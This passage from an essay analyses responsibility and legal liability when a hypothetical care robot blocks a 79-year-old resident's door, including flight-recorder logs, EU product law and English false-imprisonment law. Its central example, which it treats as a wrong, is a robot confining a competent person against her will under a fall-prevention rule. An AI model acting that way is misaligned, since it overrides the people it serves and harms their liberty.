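The Andersons argue that responsibility is easier to assign when people can trace a robot's action to a clause and the cases behind it. In Nora's case they are partly right. An investigator could quickly find that the first clause led the robot to block the door, and that every case behind the clause was about medicine. This would largely clear the ethicists, but the developer would have to explain why the robot applied the clause to a door. If a language model ran the robot, the investigator would have only the model's own account of its reasons,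 which may be unreliable.

But the clause and its cases contain nothing about the slipper, the old record or the home's decision to employ one nurse at night. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue more generally that explainable software is neither sufficient nor necessary for closing responsibility gaps. Experts may be able to explain afterwards what nobody could have predicted. And a manager who knows that a machine is unpredictable, and lets it guard bedroom doors anyway, is responsible for that decision even if nobody can explain its software.

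The clause also doesn't specify who should pay for Nora's treatment. The developer may have made the worst mistake, but the home promised to look after her and may be better insured.

### A flight recorder for robots

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's proposal in *The case for an ethical black box* would give investigators more evidence. Every robot would carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which continuously stores what the robot senses and relevant details of its internal state. In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) drafted an open standard for such recorders that also covers the robot's control decisions. UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* calls for a law requiring the recorders.

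Winfield and Jirotka's project, RoboTIPS, tested the idea by staging accidents. Volunteers played the victim and the witnesses, and investigators who hadn't seen the accident interviewed them and studied the robot's log. RoboTIPS (2025) reports that in July 2022 two investigators correctly worked out a Pepper care robot's part in an accident. In June 2023 another group found out why a toy dog had begun to behave in ways that distressed its young owner, and the causes included a software virus. For the child's sake, the team staged only the investigation in this second case, not the events that led to it.

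*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which the log was less complete. Paul, a warehouse worker in a powered exoskeleton, argued with his colleague Mike, who fell and hurt his back. Paul then ignored advice to take a break, and a box he was lifting fell on his face. His manager thought Paul had been too upset to control the suit properly. But all 12 values that the log stored every second dropped to zero at that moment, because the suit had lost power.

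Without the log, Paul could easily have become a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for the failure of an automated system he had little control over. The investigators still criticised him for working unsupervised, but also recommended a suit that doesn't freeze under load when the power fails.

The investigators couldn't settle whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no movement of the suit's arms at the time, which suggested that he hadn't, but a fault had kept the muscle sensors' readings out of the log. A recorder in Nora's robot could have a similar weakness. If it stored the robot's movements but not the camera's reading of her walk, the record would show that the robot blocked her but not why.

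These trials are encouraging, but they are few, and the recorder's inventors ran them. Winfield and colleagues also investigate only what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. Nora would also want to know who owes her compensation, which nobody can determine from the log alone.

### Paying for a broken wrist

In the European Union, Nora's simplest claim would be against the robot's maker. The revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive covers earlier ones. Member states must write the revised directive into national law by the same date. If Nora's country is late, she will probably have to rely on its older rules, because people can't normally enforce a directive directly against a private company.

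Under the new directive, a manufacturer must pay for an injury that a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. Software counts as a product, so the developer may be liable too. Nora must show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but a court can order the companies to disclose evidence and presume a defect if they refuse. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider the needs of the people it is meant for. A care robot that parks in a dark doorway in front of a 79-year-old is probably defective by this standard.

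The directive also deals with the problem of many hands. Nora can claim the full amount from the maker despite the home's mistakes, and the companies can argue among themselves about their shares.

Matthias's gap remains in one of the manufacturer's defences. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence would be weak here, because a tester could have found the defect by walking towards the robot wearing only one slipper.

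The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, will apply from 20 January 2027. It sets safety requirements for manufacturers but does not itself give Nora a claim. If the robot failed to meet a requirement intended to prevent her kind of injury, though, a court hearing her product claim would presume that it was defective. For control systems whose behaviour evolves through learning, the maker must also ensure that safety-related decisions are recorded and the record is kept for a year. The record's stated purpose is to show the authorities that the machine complies, although it resembles an ethical black box. The recording requirement may not cover a robot that stopped learning before it went on sale.

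A claim against the home or the nurse would be harder. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have helped people sue careless users of AI as well as its makers. In some cases courts would have presumed that a defendant's carelessness led to the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so national law still governs these claims.

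In England, Nora would have to prove negligence, meaning that the home or the nurse failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her injury. For professionals, courts ask whether a responsible body of colleagues would have done the same, and they can reject the colleagues' opinion if it makes no sense. There is little established practice with care robots to use for this comparison. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against letting engineers fill this gap by setting their own standard, since experts may sincerely think they did enough when the public would disagree.

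The law also treats a robot differently from an employee. If a nurse had wrongly blocked the door, the home would normally have to pay compensation even if its managers had been careful. A robot isn't an employee and can't commit a legal wrong, so Nora must show that a person or company was at fault or that the product was defective. A home may reduce its legal risk, as well as its wage bill, by replacing a night nurse with a robot.

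In the United States, state law governs most claims of this kind. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The draft is aimed at the most advanced models, so it might not cover the firm behind a simple care robot. A resident would have a good case for being a third party if her care home bought the robot, but this is less clear if she bought it herself.

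### The same night without the fall

Suppose Nora never tries to squeeze past. She sits on her bed and cries until the nurse arrives and the robot moves aside. She is unhurt, but the robot had no right to keep a competent woman in her room for 25 minutes.

Product law now gives her nothing. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not loss of liberty. Its preamble adds that privacy infringements and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves. Negligence won't help either, because English courts require actual damage and don't count ordinary distress. Other claims come closer:

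| Claim | Possible without an injury? | Nora's main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | No | Loss of liberty isn't on the list |
| Negligence | No | Distress isn't enough |
| Battery | Yes | The robot never touched her |
| False imprisonment | Yes | Somebody must have meant to confine her or knowingly risked it |
| Human rights | Yes | The home may not count as a public authority |
| Data protection | Yes | It covers only the misuse of personal information |

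In English law, battery is the intentional and direct use of unlawful force on someone. If the robot had pushed Nora back into her room, she would still have had to show that a person intended the contact, and English courts have rarely had to decide whose intention counts when a machine makes the contact.

False imprisonment fits best. It requires a complete restriction of someone's movement without lawful authority, and blocking someone's only way out qualifies, even briefly. An honest mistake is not a defence. In 2000 the House of Lords upheld an award of £5,000 to Michelle Evans, who was kept in prison 59 days too long, although the governor had calculated her release date as the courts then required. By the same reasoning, the home couldn't defend itself by saying it sincerely thought Nora was about to fall.

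However, carelessness alone isn't enough. In 2009 the Court of Appeal rejected a claim by a prisoner who was kept in his cell because prison officers were on strike. It held that false imprisonment normally requires a positive act and an intention to confine, or at least recklessness about it. A home that set its robot to keep residents in at night would probably meet this requirement, but one that switched on "fall prevention" without asking what it did could say it never meant to confine anyone. Homes would therefore have a stronger defence if they found out less about their robots. Regulators could remove this advantage by requiring manufacturers to tell every buyer, in plain words, that a robot can shut people in.

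Human rights law protects liberty and private life directly, but mainly against the state. In England, Nora could generally bring a human rights claim against a private home only if a public authority had arranged her care or paid for some of it. A court might also decide that 25 minutes was too short to count as a deprivation of liberty. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that residents of government-run nursing homes can sue over certain rights in federal law, including freedom from unnecessary restraints. The case concerned Gorgi Talevski, a man with dementia whose family said an Indiana home had used powerful drugs to restrain him.

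These remedies mostly concern physical force and confinement. A wrong report may fall under data-protection law instead. If the robot told Nora's daughter about a refusal it had no right to share, Nora could claim compensation for distress under EU law. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that such harm need not reach a minimum level of seriousness, but the claimant must prove she suffered it. Wrongful withholding might break the home's contract with Nora. Nagging is the hardest to remedy, and nine unwanted reminders in an afternoon would probably give her no claim.

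No court appears to have ruled on a care robot that wrongly overrode someone. The closest cases involve software. In 2018 an Arkansas judge stopped the state from using an algorithm that had cut disabled people's hours of home care, but on the grounds that the agency had not given proper public notice of the change. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot on its website was responsible for the wrong advice it gave a customer. A court would probably also reject a care home's attempt to blame its robot.

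There may be few court cases even as care robots become common. In 1997 the Court of Appeal in England suggested about £500 for the first hour of wrongful imprisonment. Awards have risen since, but few residents would sue their own care home for a sum like that. English homes must by law tell residents about certain serious incidents and apologise, but this duty depends on how badly someone was hurt, so it probably wouldn't cover Nora's 25 minutes.

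A home could go further voluntarily. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* proposes that people who design or use opaque medical AI take responsibility for it, even where ordinary rules wouldn't assign it to them. In Nora's case, a named manager might visit her the next morning, go through the robot's log with her, apologise and turn off the door-blocking. In England, an apology isn't in itself an admission of negligence, so the manager needn't wait for legal advice before apologising.
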